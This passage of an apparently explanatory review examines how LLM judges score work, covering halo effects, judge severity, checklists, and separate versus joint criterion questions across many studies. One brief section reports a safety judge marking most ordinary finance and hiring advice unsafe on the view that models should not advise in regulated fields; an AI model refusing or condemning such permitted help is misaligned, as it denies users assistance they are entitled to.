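| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Even a faithful judge would not score zero here, because the instructions also told the judge to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question at hand, and one fixed set of weights can't capture weights that change between questions. DeepSeek's figures may also be inflated, since without reasoning it failed to give a readable rating in roughly 13% to 17% of cases, which the benchmark counts as "no preference". Neither effect seems large enough to explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings account for about three quarters of its verdicts and DeepSeek's for about a tenth.

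The problem is no longer visible once the benchmark combines all these verdicts into a single rating per model. The five criteria explain 99.8% of the differences between those ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that the rating method hides the judges' incoherence. Averaging hundreds of noisy verdicts would also cancel out much of it. The incoherence may matter less to someone who only wants to rank models than to someone who wants to know why one particular answer lost.

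### Asking separately, tested directly

Sunkavalli's audit compares joint and separate questions on the same essays. It mainly uses 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, which marks five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. Twelve language models scored every essay three times, giving all five marks in one short reply with no room to reason first. Average residual halo was .264.

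For the direct test, six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the essays again, with a separate call for each competency (3,750 calls in total). The median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved.

This test was exploratory, added after Sunkavalli had registered the main hypotheses and collected data. It covers one kind of writing and leaves out the more expensive models. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had a halo of only .15 in the main audit, where they gave all five marks at once. Halo figures from different analyses aren't closely comparable, but judges like these may gain less from separate calls.

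Separate calls can also weaken the correlation between competencies without making the judge any better at telling them apart. The judges' answers included some random variation. In a joint call, a mark that happens to come out high can pull up the marks after it, while in separate calls the random variation is different each time. An experiment that damaged one quality at a time and scored the results both jointly and separately would show whether asking separately reduces confusion. Hu and colleagues used only separate questions, and the 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues used only joint ones.

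In their 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues had judges rate correctness, conciseness and style separately and compared the results with the joint ratings. The scores changed dramatically, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The researchers concluded that scoring everything at once had not caused the failures they had found. At first sight, this suggests that asking about each criterion separately does not reduce confusion between them.

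A stable ranking is weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a judge gives three models 8, 6 and 4 for correctness and the same three marks for style. Asked separately, it gives 8, 6 and 4 for correctness but 7, 6.5 and 6 for style. The order is unchanged on both criteria, but the style marks no longer match the correctness marks and are much closer together. The researchers report no correlations between criteria under isolation, which they would have needed to tell whether isolation reduced halo. Their result still matters to people who run leaderboards, because it suggests that separate calls may cost more without changing the ranking.

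Haldar and colleagues offer some evidence on newer models. They asked Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 to score SummEval's summaries with a separate prompt for each criterion. They examined the models' internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each criterion, they picked out the features that were active mainly on summaries the experts had rated highly, or mainly on those rated poorly. If a model applied one general notion of quality, it should have used much the same features for every criterion.

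The models kept the criteria only partly separate. When the researchers picked features for the same criterion from two halves of the data, the two sets overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen, where 1 means that the smaller set lies wholly inside the larger. For different criteria, the overlap was 0.62 in Gemma and 0.40 in Qwen. The models' scores also separated the criteria more like the experts' scores than the crowd workers', although neither model grouped the criteria as the experts had. These results are better than those Hu and colleagues found in 2024, but they don't show how much the separate prompts contributed, because the models never scored all four criteria together.

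### Whether people do any better

Sunkavalli had also planned to compare the judges' halo with that of trained human raters. The human scores were for two sets of English essays from ASAP, an American collection in which two trained people marked each essay. Residual halo among these raters was between .00 and .07 on one set and .26 on the other, for an average of .148. The language models' residual halo was .264, which exceeded the human average by slightly more than the .10 margin set in advance.

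But the models had marked Brazilian essays on one scheme and the people had marked American essays on another. Sunkavalli then had the models mark the American essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed all the scores together. The result reversed:

| | First essay set | Second essay set |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, median | .19 | .37 |
| Language models, range | .07–.36 | .27–.58 |
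| The two human raters | .36 and .47 | .53 and .59 |

No model had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because this check was also exploratory and was done after the original result was known.

The human raters' halo figures rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59 between the two analyses, though their marks hadn't changed. This is probably because the joint analysis included eleven models and only two people, so the expected mark follows the models' consensus. A person who thinks more highly of an essay than the models do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which the measure counts as halo even if the person is right. Halo figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the essays, the marking scheme and the panel of judges are all the same. The fall from .31 to .16 is more reliable because it compares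 the same models on the same essays.

### Strict and lenient judges

The largest effect in Sunkavalli's audit was severity, the tendency to mark consistently high or low. On average, Llama 3.3 scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference, out of 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Yet every model's totals correlated similarly with the human totals (.47 to .56), so an evaluator who chose a judge by that correlation would not notice the 219-point gap between these two models. The two trained raters of each American essay set differed in average severity by 1% of the scale or less, while the gap between the most and least severe models was 15% to 33% of the scale.

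This affects the choice of who answers the separate questions. In the calf example, four judges took one criterion each. If they are four different models, no one model's impression can affect every score, but a difference in how strictly they mark can look like a difference in the work. The 219-point gap is about 44 points per competency, more than one step on the ENEM scale. A student could seem weak at argument only because the strictest model marked argument. Using one model in several calls avoids this, though that model's blind spots will affect every criterion.

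Asking again doesn't reveal severity either. Sunkavalli measured repeatability as:

$$\phi(k)=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}/k}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}$ is the variation in scores between essays, $\sigma^2_{\text{rep}}$ the variation when the same judge scores the same essay again, and $k$ the number of scores averaged. A value of 1 means repeated scoring gives identical results. Nine of the twelve judges reached .80 with a single score, and the other three needed two. But the best judge's error was smaller than the usual difference between the two human raters on only one of the audit's four sets of American essays. Averaging more scores reduces random variation but does not correct a judge's consistent harshness.

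Adjusting a judge's marks to match human scores does help. When Sunkavalli did this for each judge using 100 essays that people had scored, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. Before the adjustment, with a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges failed 56% of all essays that the human reference would have passed, measured as a share of the full set. The adjustment cut this share to 10%, but it raised the share of all essays that only the judge would pass from 1% to 16%. The adjustment also has to be repeated when the model changes. All five version changes in the audit changed how harshly the judge marked, and the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points.

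### What separate questions leave in place

Asking about a criterion in a separate call can't fix a criterion that is vague or already includes another one. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 only the name of each criterion, its scores on different criteria were more alike than when it had detailed definitions. But more detail did not reliably stop damage to one quality from lowering the scores for others, so careful wording solves only part of the problem.

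A rubric's own definitions can conflate criteria, as they did in the 2025 study by Feuer and colleagues. They told judges in the definition of correctness that "short answers typically score higher on correctness", and put nearly the same sentence in the definition of conciseness. They also defined correctness to include following any instructions about style and formatting. A judge that followed these definitions exactly would mix length and style into correctness, even if it never saw the other four criteria.

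A clear definition can still mislead if it doesn't suit the work being judged. SummEval defines fluency as the absence of formatting problems, capitalisation errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences, but its summaries are entirely in lower case. The experts evidently overlooked this, since their median rating for fluency was 5 out of 5 on 86% of the summaries. Gemma matched the experts' mark on only 13% of the summaries and Qwen on 25%, and both usually marked lower. Haldar and colleagues suggest that the wording of their rubric may have contributed. The models' prompt covered only fluency, so the low marks need not reflect confusion with another criterion. The models may have applied the definition more literally than the experts did.

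Finally, a judge who answers one question usually still reads the whole work. When GPT-3.5 took 2.80 points off fluency for a conflicting fact, it had presumably noticed the conflict by comparing the text with its source. Haldar and colleagues prevented this comparison by leaving the news article out of the fluency prompt, since a judge can tell whether a sentence reads well without it. An evaluator of the calf reply could similarly show the judge of the evidence only the guideline and the sentences that cite it. Clarity is harder to isolate because its judge has to read the same four paragraphs as the judge of the diagnosis, and a model that knows the signs of a blood clot will recognise the mistake even if nobody asks about it.

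## Do separate questions make judgements more consistent?

Judging consistently is different from keeping criteria apart. A judge who lets the missed blood clot affect the mark for clarity might do so every time, and so be consistent. Judges can be inconsistent in several ways. A doctor who gives the calf reply 6 out of 10 on Monday may give it 8 on Thursday. Two doctors may give it different marks. A doctor who marks two hundred replies may grow stricter along the way, so that the last reply gets a lower mark than an equally good one near the start. Splitting the judgement could fix one of these inconsistencies without fixing the others. Consistent judgements can also be wrong, as when a judge gives every reply a 7.

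### Why several answers should be steadier than one

Suppose the verdict is the average of $n$ answers. Each answer contains a random error with variance $s^2$, and the errors in any two answers have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum is made up of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=\frac{s^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

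Averaging ten answers with unrelated errors reduces the variance to $0.10s^2$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance falls only to $0.37s^2$. Adding more questions then helps little, because the variance is still $0.31s^2$ with a hundred answers and can never fall below $0.30s^2$.

Making the errors less correlated can therefore help more than adding questions. Halo is one cause of this correlation. When Sunkavalli asked for five essay marks in separate calls, median residual halo fell from .31 to .16. If those figures approximate $r$, the variance of the five-mark average fell from 0.45 to 0.33 times that of a single mark.

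A harsh judge also makes similar errors across criteria, marking all of them down. Averaging the criterion scores should therefore do more to make one judge consistent over repeated readings than to make different judges agree.

The formula also applies to a judge who gives an overall mark ten times and takes the average. Splitting the judgement into narrow questions has an advantage over this only if it produces smaller or less correlated errors than the ten overall marks do.

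When a reply must pass every criterion, one wrong judgement can change the verdict, whereas averaging the judgements would dilute the error. Suppose a reply meets all ten of its criteria, and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. The share of criteria passed will average 0.95 and usually stay within about 0.07 of that. But the reply will pass all ten only 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), so if the judge evaluates it twice, the two verdicts will differ almost half the time. Adding more criteria lowers the pass rate further.

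### People giving one rating or several

The US National Institutes of Health refused to have reviewers rate grant proposals criterion by criterion because nobody had compared that method with overall ratings on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) made the comparison in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. Participants rated convention talks with either one overall mark or a separate mark for each of five criteria. Raters who gave separate marks agreed more closely with each other in four of the six sessions, and three of those four differences were statistically significant. A second study, on posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

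Teachers and examiners face the same choice between holistic marking, which gives an essay one grade, and analytic marking, which grades qualities such as content and organisation separately. Findings on which is more reliable are mixed, partly because researchers define the two terms differently. Yes/no questions seem to help raters who find a holistic scale hard to apply, because each question is easier to answer than choosing a single overall grade.

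*Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) comes closer to testing whether people apply the same standard across many cases. In two experiments, participants evaluated colleges on four characteristics. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the ratings those characteristics explained, which is high for someone who weighs them the same way each time. The characteristics explained more of the variation in combined separate ratings than in overall ratings. Some of this advantage is built into the method, because adding up four ratings imposes the same weighting on every college. Someone giving an overall rating might care about cost only when the teaching is poor, and a linear analysis would treat that as noise.

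The separate ratings also matched participants' choices between pairs of colleges more closely for a set of 10 colleges, but not for a set of 60. Participants still preferred to give overall ratings.

Evaluators can also keep to one standard by having each judge mark every reply on a single criterion. Suppose four judges have to mark 100 replies on four criteria. If each judge marks 25 replies on all four criteria, a harsh judge puts those 25 at a disadvantage. If each judge instead marks all 100 replies on one criterion, a harsh judge lowers every reply's mark on that criterion by much the same amount, so a weighted sum still ranks the replies fairly.

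Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, studied these two arrangements for hiring and admissions. They found that evaluators judged relative quality more accurately when each took one attribute across many applicants. Evaluators who saw everything about a few applicants worked more efficiently, because they could stop early on anyone who was clearly too weak. Wang and colleagues had recognised that the gain in accuracy might not appear, because an evaluator who has seen 20 applicants may remember only the last five. A language model that receives each piece of work in a fresh call doesn't have the others to compare, so it can't learn the range of quality in this way, though it also doesn't tire.

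### What yes/no checklists changed

The best-known evidence on language models comes from *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). People divided each criterion into parts and wrote yes/no questions, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o then added variations and more specific questions, such as whether proper nouns are spelled correctly, and removed questions that were repetitive or belonged to another criterion. As in BinEval, the score is the share of yes answers.

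Twelve models judged the summaries in SummEval and the dialogues in Topical-Chat. The researchers used Krippendorff's α to compare how closely the models agreed with each other when using the checklist and when using G-Eval, which asks for one mark per criterion. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judges | Summaries: G-Eval | Summaries: CheckEval | Dialogues: G-Eval | Dialogues: CheckEval |
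|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | .09 | .48 | .06 | .45 |
| Large open models | .05 | .67 | .01 | .67 |
| Medium open models | .04 | .56 | .07 | .50 |
| Small open models | .06 | .24 | .04 | .17 |
| GPT models | .08 | .56 | .04 | .54 |

The improvement is large, though its size depends on the measure. Under Fleiss' κ, which also corrects for chance, the gain across all twelve judges is .29 for summaries but only .11 for dialogues. CheckEval's figures also seem to measure agreement on yes/no answers, while G-Eval's measure agreement on graded marks. Lee and colleagues report that this change of format does not explain the whole gain. Small models still disagreed a good deal, even with simpler questions.

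People did not agree with one another much more than the large models did. Three annotators each gave roughly 10,000 answers to the relevance questions for 100 summaries, and their agreement was κ = .53. Adding three large models to the group lowered it only to .49.

CheckEval's judges answered several questions in one prompt, so asking questions separately can't explain its gain. In a pilot, asking one question at a time made no noticeable difference. Agreement seems to depend on how narrow the questions are, and an evaluator can narrow them without paying for separate calls.

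Recent models vary little when they repeat a judgement, which leaves little variation for separate questions to remove. In *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline*, Nguyen and Ghose (2026) had Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 judge SummEval's summaries five times each. They measured consistency as 1 minus the average gap between two repeat scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary prompt, each model's consistency averaged .97, and a checklist raised this to .98. Most of Sunkavalli's essay judges were similarly consistent.

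Agreement between the four models rose much more, from .84 to .96, but not all of the increase came from the checklist. Nguyen and Ghose used a model trained on human scores to combine the yes/no answers. For each summary, the model learned to turn every judge's answers into the same human score, which brings the judges' scores closer together even where their answers differ. The agreement measure also does not correct for chance, so scores that cluster around the average look consistent. However, agreement stayed high when the researchers left one judge out of the training.

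*Prosa* (2026) tests whether judges produce the same ranking of AI systems. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 judged 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When they gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10, the two judges that differed most put 7 of the 16 models in the same place. That number rose to 14 when all three judges answered about 13 yes/no questions per conversation, and to all 16 after the researchers removed 35% of the questions.

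The judges still disagreed about some answers. All three gave the same yes or no in 88% of cases before the filtering and 84% after it. The rankings could agree anyway because each model's score combined thousands of answers, so many of the disagreements cancelled out. A verdict on a single response would rest on only about 13 answers, and *Prosa*'s rankings do not show how stable it would be.

The perfect agreement after filtering is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same three judges and 16 models to choose which questions to drop. One filter removed any question that the two best models failed and the worst model passed, and this makes the remaining questions fit the existing ranking. The rise from 7 to 14 is better evidence because it does not depend on any filter.

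### Criteria on which judges stay inconsistent

An average over criteria can hide one on which judges are erratic. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, looked for such criteria with a method from exam design. Seven models marked the same material under an original prompt and three trivial variations, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. A statistical model then estimated the quality of each item separately from the way each prompt led the judge to use the scale. If $V$ is the variance of the estimated qualities across items and $U$ is the average error variance of those estimates, reliability is:

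$$\frac{V}{V+U}$$

A score of .7 is acceptable by convention. For dialogues, most judges reached between .70 and .87 on naturalness, coherence and engagingness, but only .34 to .53 on understandability. Understandability had just two possible marks, which limits how much a judge can express, but that can't be the full explanation because groundedness also had two and reached .70 to .73.

The number of points on the scale does affect reliability, however. When Choi and colleagues replaced the three-point scale for naturalness with a five-point one, reliability rose from .57–.87 to .91–.95. A yes/no question captures less information than a finer scale, so a checklist has to ask more questions to recover it. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but hardly changed their reliability.

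A yes/no question can still be broad. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models answer six yes/no questions about responses from GPT-4o-mini. Some responses gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, while others responded to requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The table gives α between the judges for the English responses, with the percentage of matching answers in brackets.

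| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | .40 (99.8%) | .90 (95%) |
| Is the response safe? | −.04 (74%) | .60 (92%) |
| Is it helpful? | .19 (90%) | .78 (90%) |
| Does it give warnings? | .13 (82%) | .52 (81%) |
| Does it explain its decision? | .54 (77%) | .52 (77%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | .19 (85%) | .03 (54%) |

Percent agreement and α can differ sharply. Judges agreed on refusal 99.8% of the time for advice because GPT-4o-mini hardly ever refused, so nearly every answer was no. When one answer is that common, a few disagreements are enough to lower α, so a low value should be interpreted cautiously. The −.04 for safety is harder to explain this way, because the judges also gave different answers about a quarter of the time.

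Some of that disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. Averaging over more questions would not resolve this disagreement. In other cases, a single judge gave inconsistent verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation, citing missing warnings that the English version also lacked.

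Judges are far more consistent when they can compare an answer with a known correct one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models hard exam questions, each with a candidate answer and the correct answer, and asked whether the candidate was correct. Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort made 60 versions of the judge. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, and at least 90% of them agreed on another 124.

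Most real work has no such answer key. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on everyday tasks, such as finding a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. For most tasks, a GPT-6.1 Sol judge inspects the result and decides on one yes/no criterion per turn. Human annotators judged a sample of the same criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge matched them on 250 of 278 (90%). Both sides passed more than 70% of the criteria, so they would have matched on about 60% by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, is .75.

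The judge was less reliable when the work failed a criterion. It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that annotators failed (16%), and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed (8%). On safety criteria, the judge's fails were less reliable than its passes. Annotators upheld only 10 of its 17 fails, compared with 81 of its 84 passes.

These errors matter more because a ShellBench task typically has seven or eight criteria, and a result must meet all of them to pass. Annotators rejected 6% of the judge's pass verdicts. If such errors were independent and equally likely on every criterion, annotators would uphold all eight verdicts for only about 61% of results that passed eight criteria. The errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make the true figure higher, but Koc and colleagues did not compare grades for whole tasks.

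### Disagreement that moves to the questions

CheckEval gave all twelve judges the same checklist, so its agreement figures don't measure disagreement about which questions to ask. Splitting a judgement into more questions leaves more room for that disagreement. Suppose two doctors each write ten equally weighted questions for the calf reply. One includes three about urgency: whether the reply mentions a clot, tells the man to see a doctor today and lists danger signs. The other includes only the first. If the reply fails every question about urgency and passes the rest, it scores 0.7 on one list and 0.9 on the other, even though the doctors would answer every question the same way.

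In general, let $z_k$ be the answer to question $k$, and let $w_k$ and $w'_k$ be the weights that two evaluators give it, with a weight of 0 for a question that an evaluator leaves out. If they agree on every answer, their scores still differ by:

$$S-S'=\sum_k (w_k-w'_k)\,z_k$$

In *Prosa*, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro first under overall scoring, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. With the filtered questions, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first. But GPT-5.2 had written the questions, after being given three reference responses, including one of its own. GPT-5.2 may well be the best of the sixteen models, but the judges may also agree partly because they all applied criteria it chose.

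Moving disagreement to the questions can still be an improvement, because people can argue about the list and the weights once, before anyone knows which work will benefit. A judge can't then quietly change them to favour a particular piece of work. In 2010, Arkes and colleagues tested the related idea that people like overall ratings because these leave room for appealing but illegitimate considerations. Participants evaluating job applicants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they used separate ratings.

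Good questions are hard to recognise in advance, though. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve evaluations, and that even unhelpful items often overlapped with ones people had written.

Evaluators can use disagreement to find questions that need work. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes comparing human and model answers item by item, revising the checklist and measuring agreement again. This makes sense when the questions are badly worded. But some questions produce disagreement because they are hard to answer, and an evaluator who keeps only questions with stable answers may lose them. *Prosa*'s filters dropped any question whose answer changed across three identical runs, however important the question was. An evaluator could similarly raise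 agreement on the finance advice by replacing "Is the response safe?" with "Does the response contain a disclaimer?"

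## Do separate questions make the verdict more accurate?

Judges can agree more with one another without becoming more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the scoring guidelines of three benchmarks to make them clearer, without using human labels. Five LLM judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

Splitting a judgement into separate questions makes the verdict more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others. Accuracy is usually measured against experts' marks or answers already known to be correct, and the choice of standard can determine which method is rated more accurate.

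### Other reasons a split prompt can win

Suppose a judge first marks the calf reply out of ten and then answers four questions about it, one of which is "Does the reply mention a possible blood clot?" The second verdict may be closer to a doctor's, but that may be because the questions told the judge what to look for, rather than because they were asked separately. In a fair comparison, a judge giving a single mark would see the same four questions first. It would also be allowed to write as much, since a judge usually produces more reasoning when it answers four questions than when it gives a number.

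Human ratings are another possible source of the gain. In the earlier comparison of aggregation rules, the reply that missed the clot won under equal weights and lost under weights fitted to doctors' ratings. The judges' answers were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the doctors' ratings. A judge giving a single overall verdict could have used those ratings too, for example as graded examples in its prompt.

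Human ratings can also shape the questions. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan) uses a small set of human evaluations to write more detailed rubrics, which the judge then applies much like a checklist. That is a sensible use of scarce ratings, but if such a method beats a judge that has seen no ratings, that doesn't show that splitting helped. A fair comparison would give the unsplit judge the same evaluations.

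Confounds can also make splitting look worse than it is. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had a model break two rubrics, one for school essays and one for AI responses to harmful requests, into criteria and sub-criteria. On both tests, all five judge models were further from the human marks with the split rubric than with the original rubric in a single call. GPT-4o's average error rose from 11.9% to 15.5% of the scale on essays, and from 10.5% to 19.6% on harmful requests. GPT-4.1's error barely changed on essays (13.4% to 13.6%).

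But an algorithm had chosen the weights for the split version using 85 artificial examples, which one model wrote and another checked. Dev and colleagues suspect that it fitted the weights too closely to those examples, so the problem may have been the weights rather than the questions.

### Claims made and claims left out

"Accurate" can mean that the claims in an answer are right, or that the answer includes every claim it should. Suppose a doctor's reference answer for the man with the swollen calf makes three claims: he may have a blood clot, a doctor should examine the leg today, and sudden breathlessness is an emergency. An AI system replies only, "You may have a blood clot."

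A judge that lists the claims in this reply finds only one, and it is correct. The judge never checks for breathlessness, because the reply doesn't mention it. A judge that starts from the reference checks for three items and finds that two are missing.

Let $A$ be the set of claims in the answer and $R$ the set in the reference. Precision $P$ is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and completeness $C$, which researchers usually call recall, is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers:

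$$P=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|A|},\qquad C=\frac{|A\cap R|}{|R|}$$

The short reply has a precision of 1 and a completeness of 1/3. A second reply might make all three of the doctor's claims and add that massaging the calf will disperse the clot, which is false and dangerous. Its precision is 3/4 and its completeness is 1. A judge who checks only for the reference's claims would give it full marks, since the advice about massage isn't in the reference.

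### The case for splitting: DeCE

The most favourable result for splitting comes from legal questions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeCE, a method that measures precision and completeness separately. The paper used 224 questions about American law, each with a reference answer written by attorneys. The reference answers separate required information from helpful additions, such as extra cases that support a point.

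To measure precision, a model lists the elements of the AI system's answer and checks each against the whole reference. To measure completeness, the model turns the required information into criteria and checks whether the answer meets each one. Legal experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the model wrote. They changed 12%, rejected seven and added 20. Some of the original criteria were too narrow. For example, one required either of two named court cases, and an expert revised it to also allow any other case that established the same principle.

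Experts then assessed 100 answers for precision and completeness. Yu and colleagues combined the two into a score called $F_2$, which gives more weight to completeness:

$$F_2=\frac{5PC}{4P+C}$$

In the calf example, the short reply scores 0.38 and the reply with the dangerous advice scores 0.94. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with the experts'. Every method used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the reference answer.

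| Method | Precision | Completeness | $F_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCE | .69 | .80 | .78 |
| GPTScore | .69 | .56 | .48 |
| G-Eval | .66 | .53 | .42 |
| RAGChecker | .62 | .39 | .38 |
| One overall mark | – | – | .35 |

DeCE's lead comes entirely from completeness. GPTScore, which doesn't break the answer into elements, did just as well on precision. RAGChecker checks each claim in the answer against the reference and each claim in the reference against the answer, but did worse than GPTScore on both measures. One difference is that RAGChecker gives every claim in the reference equal weight, whereas DeCE's completeness score uses only what the attorneys marked as required. So part of DeCE's advantage may come from the attorneys' judgment of which points matter.

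The standard also favoured DeCE. Yu and colleagues chose $F_2$ partly because DeCE's completeness scores matched the experts' better than its precision scores did. The experts' own $F_2$ scores also came from assessing completeness and precision separately, as DeCE does.

Experts had also given GPT-4o's answers overall marks from 0 to 4, using the unsplit judge's rubric. The order reversed on those marks, with a correlation of .59 for the unsplit judge and .46 for DeCE. Each method did best at predicting marks that experts had produced in the same way.

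Someone who wants to know a lawyer's overall opinion of an answer might therefore prefer the unsplit judge. DeCE is more useful for finding out what went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically covered nearly all the required points, but the reference supported only about 42% of what it wrote, which is its precision. A legal model that Yu and colleagues trained had a precision of about 50% but covered fewer of the required points. Low precision isn't always a fault, because an answer also loses precision when it cites a good case that the attorneys didn't list.

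### Splitting the answer or the reference

Zhang tested whether it matters which text the judge splits into claims. Each judge received a question, a reference and an answer, and decided whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. The judge listed the answer's claims in one design, the reference's claims in a second, and both in a third. The fourth design used a holistic rubric that named the qualities to consider, including completeness, and told the judge not to split anything. To control for several confounds, Zhang made the instructions about equally detailed and used a single call in every design.

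On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose references answer several readings, Zhang made incomplete answers by keeping only the first half of the reference's answers. The complete answers were exact copies of the reference. The share of correct verdicts was:

| Judge | Splits the answer | Holistic rubric | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 77.75% | 85% | 97.5% | 90% |
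| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72% | 93.25% | 80.25% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55% | 69.75% | 86.75% | 75.5% |

Splitting the answer was 7.25 to 15.5 points worse than not splitting. Splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.25 points better than the holistic rubric but used 28% to 29% more tokens, the units of text that providers charge for.

The losses came mostly from the incomplete answers, as expected from the calf example. GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of these as incomplete when it listed the answer's claims, and 87% when it listed the reference's claims. Making both lists was worse than listing only the reference's claims, even though the judge still had the same information about what was missing.

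The prompt for splitting the answer did not mention completeness, which could explain the gap, so Zhang tried a version that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness". On a sample of 50 answers, Opus 4.6 was still right only 78% of the time, compared with 88% to 94% for three versions of the holistic rubric. Limiting how much the judges could write didn't change the ranking of the methods either.

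The disadvantage disappears when the mistakes are false statements. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, judges were right 96% to 98% of the time when they split the answer, compared with 93% to 97% when they used the holistic rubric. The difference was statistically significant for two of the four judges.

Zhang's labels are artificial, though, and they suit the design that won on ASQA. An answer counts as incomplete if it lacks half of the reference, and a judge that goes through the reference point by point does almost exactly that check. A person might be more lenient. For example, one answer to a question about the ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment gave the right date but omitted when Congress passed it. Zhang originally labeled the answer partly supported, but judged it fully supported on rereading.

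Zhang relabelled 60 answers in this way and changed nine labels, all on answers from ASQA, which reversed the order. Judges that split the answer got 54 or 55 right, those with the holistic rubric got 52 or 53, and those that split the reference got 50 to 52. Gaps of one or two answers are too small to show which design is better in general, especially with only one person labelling. But the reversal makes sense, because a judge that notices every omission will disagree more often with a labeller who forgives some of them.

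Judges that split the reference were also strict with answers that models had written freely, accepting only 16% to 38% of the full answers as complete. Some of those answers probably did leave something out, but a good answer doesn't need to cover everything in a particular reference.

### One call or many

Zhang's judges split the evaluation into parts within a single call, so the results don't show whether asking each question in a separate call helps. Dev and colleagues tested this more directly on two biology benchmarks with itemised rubrics. Judges either marked a piece of work in one call or answered yes or no to each item in a separate call, and the researchers added up the answers. The first benchmark has 48 written answers with 1 to 22 items each. The second has 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software. The figures are average errors as a share of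 the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Written answers: one call | Written answers: call per item | Agent records: one call | Agent records: call per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |

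On the written answers, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, though most of the differences are small enough to be chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. If so, the benefit of separate calls should shrink as models improve, at least for lists of this length.

Every judge did worse with separate calls on the agent records, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens. This seems to conflict with the idea behind factored evaluation, which is supposed to help most with long work. However, the separate calls divided only the criteria, and each call still contained the full record. A yes/no answer may also lose the partial credit a judge can give when scoring the whole task from 0 to 6.

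The newest comparison, by Rao and Callison-Burch, used identical wording whether judges received the questions separately or all at once, so extra detail in the questions can't explain any difference. The researchers compared their three LLM judges with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models always see the whole rubric at once, and their answers stayed fixed. If separate calls made the LLM judges much more accurate, they should have beaten the decision models more often.

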